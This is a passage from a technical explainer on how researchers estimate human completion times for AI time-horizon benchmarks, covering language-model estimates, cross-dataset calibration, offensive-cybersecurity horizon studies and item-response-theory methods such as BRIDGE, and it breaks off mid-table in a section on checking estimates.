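Examples of tasks with known times give the model a scale for its estimates. Anthropic added ten tickets with their true times to its prompt, and the correlations between estimated and measured times barely changed. But correlation is a poor test of examples, because they can mainly correct a constant factor in the estimates, which doesn't affect correlation.

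The *BRIDGE* prompts give typical ranges instead of individual tasks, such as 5 to 15 minutes for trivial fixes and one to four hours for complex ones. These ranges have the same boundaries as the categories that annotators used for SWE-bench Verified, and *BRIDGE* uses those categories to check estimates. A model that sorts issues into the right category will therefore also seem to estimate times accurately. The highest range, "240+ minutes", doesn't distinguish a five-hour issue from a fifty-hour one. The software prompt also tells the model to lean slightly toward higher estimates when unsure, because engineers usually underestimate. That may be true of engineers, but the instruction would worsen the estimates of a model that already overestimates.

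### Combining several answers

A single estimate depends partly on chance, partly on the wording of the prompt and partly on the model. Repeating the same prompt with the same model reduces only the effect of chance. Averaging over a few wordings reduces the effect of wording, which is usually small. Differences between models can be much larger. Epoch AI used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between their estimates. The models therefore agreed closely on which pull requests would take longer, but for the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

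The ordinary mean is a poor way to combine such answers, because one very high estimate can outweigh all the others:

| Three estimates | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.1 hours | 3 hours |
| 2, 3 and 20 hours | 8.3 hours | 4.9 hours | 3 hours |

The geometric mean suits estimates that are off by a factor, and it reduces noise best when all the estimates are reasonable, because it uses every answer. The median ignores how far away the extremes are, so it is safer when a model sometimes misreads the task or confuses minutes with hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used geometric means, and Epoch AI used the median.

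With only three models, though, taking the median may help less than it seems to. If one model nearly always gives the highest estimate and another the lowest, the median is nearly always the third model's estimate, so its noise remains. The scale of the results then depends on that model, and replacing one of the three could shift every estimate. A geometric mean would spread that dependence over all three models, but neither method removes a bias they all share.

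The average time across many tasks depends on how it is calculated. Anthropic's 2025 study took the median estimate for each type of work in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks, and reported an overall average of about 90 minutes. Its 2026 report used nearly the same prompts and gave an average of 3.1 hours for Claude.ai. People may have brought longer tasks to Claude by then. But the 2026 figure also appears to be a plain average over conversations, which a few conversations about very long tasks can raise a great deal without affecting the medians.

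METR adds up the judge's estimates over each person's day, so the largest errors affect the total most. The estimate of 785 minutes for evaluating 23 tools adds about as much to the total as 39 tasks of 20 minutes each. If the true figure were 400 minutes, that one estimate would inflate the day's total by more than six hours.

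## Putting estimates from different datasets on one scale

Few benchmarks cover the whole range from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take days, so researchers combine several, and the human times in each usually come from a different source. Suppose one dataset has programming tasks that took contractors two hours, and another has hacking challenges that the first team in a contest solved in 30 minutes. If about 100 people attempted the hacking challenges, METR's figures on the spread between individuals imply that a typical professional would need seven times as long as the winner, or 3.5 hours. The hacking challenges would then be longer than the programming tasks, even though their recorded time is a quarter as long.

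Pooling the two datasets as they stand would distort the fitted curve. An AI system that completes most of the programming tasks but few of the hacking challenges would seem to do better on two-hour tasks than on 30-minute ones. To avoid this, the researcher needs a reference that both datasets share. Using the same language model to estimate times for both isn't enough, because it may overestimate how long programming tasks take and underestimate how long hacking challenges take.

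### Sharing anchors between datasets

The simplest way to put two datasets on one scale is to include the same few example tasks, with trusted times, in the prompt whenever the model estimates a task from either dataset. The examples should include both kinds of task, since knowing that a Python fix took 80 minutes helps little in estimating how long it takes to reverse-engineer a program. The researcher also needs to hold out some tasks with known times to check that the model adjusts to the examples.

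Researchers can also use tasks from one dataset as references for the next. They start with the dataset whose times they trust most and judge tasks in a second dataset against it ("about twice as long as this one"). Tasks from the second can then serve as references for a third. Errors multiply with each step. If both steps inflate times by a factor of 1.5, the third dataset's times are 2.25 times too long. If the two errors are independent and each is typically a factor of 1.5, the typical combined error is a factor of about 1.8, because they partly cancel. Any error in the first dataset's times carries over in full to all the others.

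### Fitting a correction

The third method leaves the estimates alone and corrects them afterwards. The researcher obtains measured times for a few tasks in each dataset and fits a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

log(true time) = *a* + *b* · log(estimate)

This is the same as raising the estimate to a power and multiplying by a constant: true time = e^*a* × estimate^*b*. When *b* is 1, every estimate is off by the same factor, and *a* corrects it. A *b* above 1 spreads the estimates out, which undoes compression, and a *b* below 1 pulls them together.

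Here are five invented anchors from a software project:

| Task | Estimate | Measured time | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a field in a form | 10 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Fix a wrong unit in a chart | 20 min | 8 min | 11 min |
| Repair a failing file upload | 40 min | 46 min | 30 min |
| Add a filter to a search page | 80 min | 64 min | 85 min |
| Replace the login system | 160 min | 256 min | 240 min |

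The longest estimate is 16 times the shortest, but the longest measured time is 64 times the shortest, so the estimates are compressed. With times in minutes and natural logarithms, the best-fitting line has *a* = −2.13 and *b* = 1.5. An easier way to write it is

corrected time = 30 minutes × (estimate / 40 minutes)^1.5

The correction changes a 60-minute estimate for a new task to 55 minutes. Corrected estimates for individual anchors are still off by a factor of up to 1.5, because the correction removes the average error but not the noise.

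If the model estimates 16 hours for another task, the formula gives a corrected time of 59 hours. But five anchors don't determine *b* precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from 1 to 2. The table below shows the corrected times for three values of *b*, with each line passing through the middle of the data.

| Estimate | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 15 min | 11 min | 7.5 min |
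| 80 min | 60 min | 85 min | 120 min |
| 16 hours | 12 hours | 59 hours | 288 hours |

The choice of *b* changes the answer by a factor of two at 20 or 80 minutes, and by a factor of 24 at 16 hours.

Even that range is valid only if the line stays straight. An estimator might compress its estimates for short tasks because it lacks access to the code, then overestimate very long tasks because it misses shortcuts. More anchors would narrow the range for *b*, but only long anchors can show whether the line bends. Long tasks usually lack measured times, so the correction has the least support for the tasks where researchers are most likely to want it.

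Applying the correction to every task changes a time horizon by the same formula, so it multiplies the horizon's growth rate on the logarithmic scale by *b*. With *b* = 1.5, a doubling time of six months would become four months.

### Hacking tasks on a contest scale

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the study personally, could not afford to time professionals, so he or she combined five datasets with times from several sources.

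| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal tasks) | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Some done by hand for timing, the rest estimated |
| NL2Bash (turning requests into terminal commands) | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | Estimated with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' hacking challenges) | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | Estimated with AI help |
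| NYUCTF (university contests) | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | Estimated with AI help |
| CyBench (international contests) | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | First-solve times |

For the three datasets with AI-assisted times, Peters estimated times for some anchor tasks by hand, had Claude Opus 4 estimate a subset of the tasks, reviewed the answers, and repeated this until the whole dataset was covered. The reference tasks for the other two sets of challenges came from CyBench, and the beginners' set used its simpler tasks. One CyBench task requires tricking a key-storage service into granting administrator access, and the first team to solve it took about 7.5 hours.

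Only 40 of the 552 tasks had a time from a contest, and those 40 set the scale for another 150. The review was also weakest on the hardest tasks; Peters reports relying heavily on AI as tasks grew longer and more complex. An attempt to collect more submission times failed because most old contest websites were missing or inaccessible, and the dataset authors did not reply.

Peters tested nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one attempt per task. On the contest challenges, an attempt failed if the model didn't solve the task within 15 or 25 tool calls, such as running a command. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months and reached six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. METR's figure for software at the time was about an hour. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributes to noise from single attempts and the small number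 of long tasks.

The anchors may account for much of the tenfold gap between hacking and software. Peters notes that elite contest teams probably work much faster than the professionals METR timed, and agreed in reply to a commenter that using first-solve times "could be a significant contributor" to the low horizons. Given METR's estimate of how much individuals' times vary, the fastest of about 440 independent attempts would take a tenth of the typical time. First-solve times from a large contest could therefore explain the whole gap in principle, though teamwork would offset some of the effect.

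Peters also suggests that hacking may simply be harder for AI models. An attack often requires a long search with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin it, whereas a programmer can usually see an error message and try again. The study cannot separate this explanation from the effect of the contest anchors, since both make the hacking horizon shorter.

The contest scale could also have affected the growth rate, because it did not apply to the short terminal tasks. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on all contest challenges, so terminal tasks largely determine their horizons, while the 2025 horizons depend much more on the contests. If the contest times were seven times too short and the terminal times were right, the best 2025 horizon would rise from 6 to about 42 minutes, and the earliest horizons would hardly change. That would add nearly three doublings to the roughly 13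 that the original trend implies between GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the doubling time would fall from five months to about four.

### The successor with professional estimates

Peters and Jack Payne later planned to fix these problems. They would pay a security expert to estimate the times and reconcile the estimates with first-solve times where available. They would run each model three to five times on each task. They would also add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use vulnerabilities in real software, because all the longer tasks in the first study came from contests.

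The project grew from one expert to ten security professionals, in a study that Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that grew out of the same grants, published the study. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that the resulting dataset has 291 tasks with completion transcripts and time estimates that the ten professionals calibrated. Their judgment thus replaced a software engineer's review of Claude's answers, although many of the times may still be estimates rather than timed baselines.

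Lyptus put the 50% horizon at 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026. The doubling time was 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. The 9.8-month figure is almost twice the five months that Peters had found over a similar period, whereas correcting the contest times alone would shorten the doubling time.

A possible reason is that the short tasks changed too. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists the Lyptus times for each dataset, and the five original ones compare as follows:

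| Dataset | Times in 2025 | Times in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1–30 seconds | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds–4 minutes | 9.5 seconds–18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds–10 minutes | 4.5–41 minutes |
| NYUCTF | 2 minutes–6 hours | 35 minutes–6.8 hours |
| CyBench | 2 minutes–25 hours | 37 minutes–6.3 hours |

The shortest time rose in every dataset, while the longest CyBench time fell to a quarter of its old value. Both changes make sense for contest challenges, where winners are fast but the clock keeps running while a team sleeps or works on something else. However, the newer study has fewer tasks in total than the older one had in these five datasets, so some of the change could come from tasks being dropped rather than retimed.

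Across the five datasets, the ratio of the longest to the shortest time fell from 90,000 to about 4,900. If a straight-line correction had shrunk the range that much, its *b* would be about 0.75, and a five-month doubling time would become 6.7 months. By this rough calculation, the new times could explain only part of the slower growth.

The new horizons are also much higher. Extrapolating back from 3.1 hours with a doubling time of 5.7 months gives about 70 minutes for June 2025, compared with six minutes in the first study. The trend value is somewhat lower because GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 both did better than the trend. Even so, most of the difference between the horizons for hacking and for METR's software tasks seems to have disappeared.

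The professional estimates can't explain the whole difference, because Lyptus also gave the models a larger budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising this budget to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, with no change in the human times. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refitting those models' 2025 results on the tasks the studies share, once with the old human times and once with the new, would isolate the effect of the time estimates.

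### WeirdML and its author's guesses

Human completion times for WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, come from several estimators even though it is a single dataset. In one task, a program must learn to tell which of five shapes is hidden among scattered points. Answers get a score instead of a pass or fail, so the benchmark's author counted reaching 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task as separate achievements, which made 85 human completion times to estimate.

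The author asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a median AI researcher would need to reach each score. The prompt described the task, the researcher's computer and software, and the limit of five official submissions. It also included programs that AI models had written for the task, with their output and scores, up to one for every ten-point range of scores. These examples show what a given score requires but don't include human times, so an estimator can't use them to check whether its time estimates are too high or too low.

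The four estimators' times sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, with Claude Opus 4.5's usually near the bottom. The author entered each AI attempt in the fit four times, once with each estimator's time, rather than averaging the estimates. One success could therefore count as a success on both a 2-hour task and a 20-hour task. The author expects this to have little effect on the 50% horizon but to bias the slope of the curve, because it spreads the results along the time axis.

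The resulting horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. To check the scale, the author guessed the human times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' estimates. The guesses were a third of the models' estimates at the 25% score and an eighth of them at the 95% score.

For high scores, the models often predicted weeks or months of work. The author thinks these estimates are too high, because someone with that much time would find shortcuts, such as simulating extra data, working out how the data had been made, or labeling it by hand. The prompt may also have raised the estimates, since it told the models to give a very large time if a score seemed impossible. The author is less sure that the estimates for low scores are too high.

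Using the guesses to correct all the estimates cut the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8 and lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 to 5.7 months. Growth slowed because the correction shortened the times for high scores the most, and strong models reach those scores more often. Its effect on growth was equivalent to that of a straight-line correction with *b* of about 0.84. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 38 hours to between 5 and 13 hours, a range that includes METR's figure of about 12 hours.

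The author says the agreement with METR is probably a coincidence, and caution is warranted because the times for the three anchor tasks are one person's guesses, not measurements. The original estimates also gave more consistent results across score thresholds than the corrected ones. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 3.8 to 5.8 months before the correction and 4.4 to 6.8 months after it. The intervals overlap, but both use the same AI results, so the difference comes from the change of scale, and more attempts by the models would not remove it. WeirdML provides much stronger evidence for a doubling time of around five or six months than for any particular number of hours.

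### Many sources of time in one chart

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares time horizons for software, mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. METR took most of the AI results from public sources and the human times from whatever sources it could find.

| Benchmark | Human times |
|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Mostly timed baselines |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | Annotators' guesses for an engineer who knows the code |
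| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' time annotations |
| MATH (contest problems) | One of METR's researchers timed himself |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty, from the author's own practice |
| Mock AIME (a mathematics exam) | The time a student should allow for each question |
| OSWorld (using a computer's graphical interface) | Lengths of human demonstrations |
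| WebArena (using websites) | Times in recordings of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench (robot manipulation) | Lengths of demonstrations |
| Tesla's driving software | Distance driven, at an assumed 30 or 60 miles per hour |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video |

The estimates also differ in how they treat failed attempts. For OSWorld, MATH and the mock exam, METR lengthened the times to reflect how often people fail. The adjusted time is the total people would spend, on average, if they tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. For OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, this multiplies each task's time by 1.4.

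The adjustment has a much larger effect on the exam. Students get 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times rise by the same ratio from each question to the next, the first takes about 5 minutes and the last about 24. METR put a good student's chance of success at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. Dividing each time by the chance of success leaves the first at about 5 minutes but raises the last to almost four hours, which is longer than the entire exam.

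METR did not adjust the times for its own tasks because many of the human failures on them had causes that don't apply to AI models. It notes that this may make its horizons look short compared with those from other datasets. The adjustment would roughly double the times for METR's longer tasks, where only about half the attempts succeeded.

A different choice of time source could easily reorder the software, mathematics and science benchmarks, because their horizons were all within roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap that is harder to explain by the human times alone. METR also warns that the growth trends are fairly sensitive to how the estimated times are distributed.

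Linking two benchmarks by stretching one set of times until AI success falls equally fast with task length on both can produce implausible estimates. On LiveCodeBench, for example, success falls much faster with estimated time than it does on METR's tasks. For the slopes to match, the hard puzzles would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of five times. METR considers that unlikely and suspects that the hard puzzles differ from the easy ones in more than length.

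Some sources of time estimates don't track difficulty, so no anchor can put them on a common scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but a person with a playback bar could answer many of the questions without watching the whole video. METR left video out of its main comparison. It also examined SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1 model.

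## Inferring human time from which tasks AI models solve

*BRIDGE*, from February 2026, estimates how long a task takes humans from which AI models solve it, whereas the estimates described so far depend on a person or a language model judging the task's length. A task is probably harder if only stronger models solve it. Once tasks with known human times have been used to convert difficulty into time, nobody has to read a new task or estimate its length.

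### Item response theory

The share of AI models that solve a task is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it depends on which models tried. A hard task that only the best models of 2025 attempted could have a success rate of 80%, while an easier one that mostly older models attempted could have 30%. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. *BRIDGE* uses a version with two numbers for each task:

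P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

P is the probability that a model solves the task, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's latent difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. When θ equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The discrimination *a* sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. It averages 3.92 on METR's tasks, where a model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty would succeed 98% of the time. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, *a* averages 1.10, and a model with the same advantage would succeed 75% of the time.

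METR's time horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of *b*. METR supplies those times and fits the other parameters, whereas *BRIDGE* fits *a*, *b* and θ from successes and failures alone. It finds the values that best explain which models solved which tasks, assuming beforehand that extreme values are unlikely. The fit doesn't need a result for every possible pair of model and task, and the researchers had results for only 51% of them. Where METR had run a model on a task several times, the researchers counted the pair as a success if at least half the runs succeeded.

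The fitted difficulties have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every θ and every *b* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every *a*. A difficulty of 2.5 therefore can't be converted to minutes until tasks with known times set the scale.

### From difficulty to minutes

For its anchors, *BRIDGE* uses 170 tasks from METR's original suite and fits a straight line:

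log(human time) = intercept + slope × *b*

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. The line has an R² of 0.81, so it accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

The fit is close, but METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, so the remaining 19% of the variation is still large. If the times were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error for a single task would be about a factor of four.

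To see how the conversion works, suppose six models with known abilities each attempt a new task once, and the task's discrimination is 1.5.

| Model's ability θ | Result | Chance of success if *b* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | 2% |
| 1 | Fails | 10% |
| 2 | Fails | 32% |
| 3 | Solves it | 68% |
| 4 | Solves it | 90% |
| 5 | Solves it | 98% |

A difficulty of 2.5 fits these results best, halfway between the abilities of the strongest model that failed and the weakest that succeeded. If a task with *b* = 0 takes a person 10 minutes (an invented figure), this one takes 10 × 2.26^2.5, or about 77 minutes.

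If the model with an ability of 3 had failed through bad luck, the best-fitting difficulty would be about 3.5, and the estimate would more than double, to about three hours. Single results matter less when many models have tried a task. The dataset includes more than 100 systems for SWE-bench Verified but only nine for Cybench, the set of hacking contest challenges.

The method also requires at least one model to solve the task. If every model fails, the results show only that the task is too hard for them, and the estimate depends on the assumptions made about extreme values. The researchers therefore left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved. This is a considerable limitation, because current models cannot solve many of the long tasks that nobody has timed.

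### Two comparisons with human times

SWE-bench Verified allows a partial check, since annotators sorted its 500 issues into four time categories. *BRIDGE* did not use those categories in its calibration. Its estimates matched them as follows:

| Annotators' category | Issues | Estimates in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
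| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |
| All | 500 | 41.6% |

The researchers stress that this is better than they got from prompting language models or from plain success rates. But putting every issue in the second category would have been right 52% of the time. The estimates still add some information to such a guess, because the median estimate rises from each category to the next. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, is 0.23.

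Most of the estimates cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, so the method probably underestimated the times for many of the 15-to-60-minute issues. One would expect overestimates instead, because METR's times come from newcomers, while the annotators assumed some familiarity with the code.

AI models may find these issues easy partly because they come from public projects, whose fixes the models could have seen in training. That would make an issue easier for a model without changing how long it takes a person. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, looked at an issue in the Django web framework that OpenAI had discussed as an example of such contamination. AI agents solved it 72% of the time, and it was about half a standard deviation easier than Krsteski and Meyer had predicted from its text and other features.

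Faulty tasks have the opposite effect. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The description of one of these faulty tasks, another Django issue, left out necessary information. Agents solved it only 9% of the time, and Krsteski and Meyer found it 1.4 standard deviations harder than predicted. A method that infers time from failures would conclude that such an issue takes a long time. This may account for some of the longest estimates in *BRIDGE*, which reach 64 hours, although the annotators expected only three of the 500 issues to take more than four hours.

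The result on Cybench looks much better. The estimate was between half and twice the recorded human time for 12 of 13 tasks (92.3%). Only those 13 of the benchmark's 40 tasks remained in the comparison, so the 95% confidence interval for this share is wide, from 64% to almost 100%. The R² was 0.45, which means the squared errors were 45% smaller than if every task had been given the average time.

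Another problem is that the estimates matched Cybench's human times, which are first-solve times. If the winners were the fastest of about 100 people, a correct estimate for a professional would have been about seven times as long.

So either the winning teams were not much faster than METR's contractors would have been, or the method underestimates how long a professional needs. Errors in opposite directions may also have partly canceled out. The researchers gave each AI agent at most 15 steps per attempt and note that some models may have refused hacking requests. The step limit and any refusals would make the tasks look harder, and therefore longer, than they are.

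### How independent is the six-month trend?

To track progress over time, *BRIDGE* takes the most capable AI model from each two-month period and finds its 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. This horizon doubles about every six months and reaches roughly two hours in late 2025. The researchers call the result independent validation of METR's trend, for which Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months.

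Some of this agreement is built into the method. The researchers base their argument for the straight line on METR's finding. They reason that if capability grows exponentially, θ should rise steadily over the years, and that *b*, which is on the same scale as θ, should therefore rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. But the growth of θ over the years can't be used to infer how long tasks take people unless capability is already measured in human time, as METR does. The calibration also uses METR's tasks, human times and AI results, so for a model that METR tested, the new horizon is largely a recalculation of the old one.

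Nguyen and Fithian used their own item response model to estimate the abilities of AI models on METR's tasks, then rescaled the estimates with the straight line that best fitted METR's horizons. The result was almost identical to METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996.

Newer models provide a fairer test. The METR results in the *BRIDGE* dataset end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The ability estimates for o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come entirely from other benchmarks, so these models' horizons could have grown at a quite different rate. The scale of those horizons still comes from METR, though, and few models attempted both METR's tasks and the other benchmarks. Six did so for SWE-bench Verified, only GPT-4o did for Cybench, and none did for GDPval or MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. The times for those last two benchmarks therefore depend on a chain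 of comparisons through the others.

The match with METR's trend is also less close than it appears. METR's seven-month doubling time covers models since 2019, while the trend in *BRIDGE* starts with GPT-3.5 in 2022. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, a little over four months. The two-hour horizon for the best model of late 2025 is also slightly shorter than the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR had already found for GPT-5, an earlier model.

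The method may underestimate the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5 has results only from SWE-bench Verified, and when a model solves most of a benchmark, its few failures give little evidence of how much harder a task it could solve. The problem has since worsened, as Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives a top score of 97% in September 2026, which leaves only 15 failures, some possibly caused by faulty tests.

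The researchers tested the straight line against data, and it fitted well. Their estimates also rise in the right order across the SWE-bench categories, which the calibration did not use. The upward trend remained clear when they resampled the leading models 2,000 times to calculate a confidence interval, and they report that their estimates are stable when some of the data are removed, so the trend does not depend on a few lucky results. But removing data cannot reveal errors in METR's human times or a curve in the true relationship, because every new fit uses the same human times and assumes a straight line.

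The results on MLE-bench are weaker support than they seem. The researchers treated a valid entry, an above-median entry and a medal as three separate tasks for each competition. The estimated human times rise in that order, and most of the estimates for medals are between 4 and 64 hours. But an entry that wins a medal also meets the two lower standards, so the order was almost guaranteed.

The six-month figure is moderate evidence that AI models improved at a broadly similar rate on benchmarks METR had not used. It is much weaker evidence that METR's human times are right, because it was calculated on the assumption that they are.

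### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight line on METR's 228 tasks from January 2026 and the results of 26 AI models. They allowed difficulty to follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time rises, with the same curve for every AI model. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is on average barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

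A flexible curve can fit noise in the data, so they also tested the curve on tasks it had not been fitted to. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On average, the curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the period around GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch hardly affects METR's recent horizons.

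It matters much more for converting difficulty into time. Suppose difficulty rises by only half a unit between 2 and 30 minutes. On the curve, an error of half a unit could then produce an estimate of 30 minutes for a 2-minute task. On the straight line in *BRIDGE*, half a unit changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.5. This avoids such large errors, but it would also give the 2-minute and 30-minute tasks nearly the same time. That may be one reason *BRIDGE* separated the two shortest SWE-bench categories so poorly, since the boundary between them is 15 minutes.

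Nguyen and Fithian do not establish why the curve flattens. It may be partly because people spend time reading instructions and working out how to submit, which can make up much of the total on short tasks. This time varies for reasons that have little to do with how difficult the task is for AI.

One paper proposes two checks for anyone who expresses AI capability in human time. The first, predictiveness, is whether tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI. It is tested by plotting each task's difficulty against the logarithm of its human time, with both measured in standard deviations. The reference line has a slope of 0.71, which means that human time accounts for half the variation in difficulty. In METR's task suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

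The second check, comparability, is whether multiplying human time by a given factor increases difficulty by the same amount at every task length. The plot for this check shows each AI model's estimated chance of success against its release date, with one line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the increase in difficulty were the same everywhere, lines for lengths separated by the same ratio would be about equally far apart. But the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly overlap.

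A straight-line fit cannot reveal this problem because it assumes that the lines are evenly spaced. The same applies to *BRIDGE*, and the risk is greatest for its longest estimates. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. An estimate of 64 hours for a medal in a machine learning competition assumes that the relation stays linear beyond that point, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should.

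The two checks do not cover everything. They take for granted that the human times are accurate and that the tasks represent real work.

### Other kinds of work

The link between human time and difficulty looks weaker in more varied sets of tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimated difficulty from the results of 497 AI agents on 17 benchmarks and compared it with human time for the 1,676 tasks where a time was available. The rank correlation was only about 0.42, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. METR's suite has just 228 tasks, so most of these times must come from other sources, and differences in how people defined and collected them may explain some of the weakness.

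In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from ordinary jobs, and 41 AI models answered them. People with experience in each job rated the answers and reported how long the task would take. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

AI success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. The same calculation on METR's data gave a drop of 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. Time and success had no statistically significant link in 11 of the 22 occupation groups. Some of those groups had few ratings, but healthcare practitioners had more than 5,000 and still showed almost no link. Computing and mathematical jobs had a drop of 0.29, so METR's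 focus on software does not by itself explain its larger drop.

Errors in the reported times would flatten the relationship, and these times are probably quite inaccurate, because nobody was timed and nearly everyone gave a figure after reading the AI answers. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. METR's estimate of the spread between individual attempts implies a median deviation of about a factor of 1.7. Workers' guesses are probably off by more than that, so measurement error may well explain part of the gap, though probably not all.

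The format of the tasks may explain more. Each description had to contain everything needed in about 150 words, and each answer was limited to 700 words. This leaves out much of what can make a long job hard for AI, such as working through many files or keeping track of changes over several days. Reviewers also judged only the written answer, and may have missed mistakes in work that would take days to check properly. Mertens and colleagues point instead to the nature of the work, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs often do not.

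When the relationship is this flat, success rates are of little use for inferring time, because an error of seven percentage points in the success rate would change the inferred time tenfold. For much the same reason, the researchers put little weight on their finding that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 2.7 months. They prefer to report that success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025.

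The GDPval estimates in *BRIDGE* deserve similar caution. They cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short given that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks to reflect their work. GDPval has the lowest discrimination of the benchmarks, so each success or failure provides less information about difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro graded the work, and work "close to meeting the requirements" counted as success. This lenient standard makes the tasks look easier and therefore shorter.

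Even where longer tasks are clearly harder, the conversion can differ between kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 long tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, such as filing an expense claim using receipts scattered across several websites. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that annotators expected to take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of the tasks expected to take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task expected to take longer.

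METR estimated the software time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version of Opus, at about 12 hours. A scale calibrated with software tasks could therefore overestimate the human time for a 40-minute expense claim that Opus 4.7 usually fails, putting it at more than a day's work. Inferring human times for tasks like these would require timing people on computer-use tasks.

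## Checking estimates against measured times

An estimated time can look reasonable and still be wrong by a large factor, whether it comes from a prompt or from AI results. The most direct check is to run the estimator on tasks that people have already been timed on and compare its estimates with the measured times. How accurate the estimator appears depends heavily on which measure of accuracy the researcher uses.

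### What to compute

Suppose two models estimate how long five tasks would take a developer, and a developer has been timed doing all five. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Measured time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a setting | 5 min | 50 min | 10 min |
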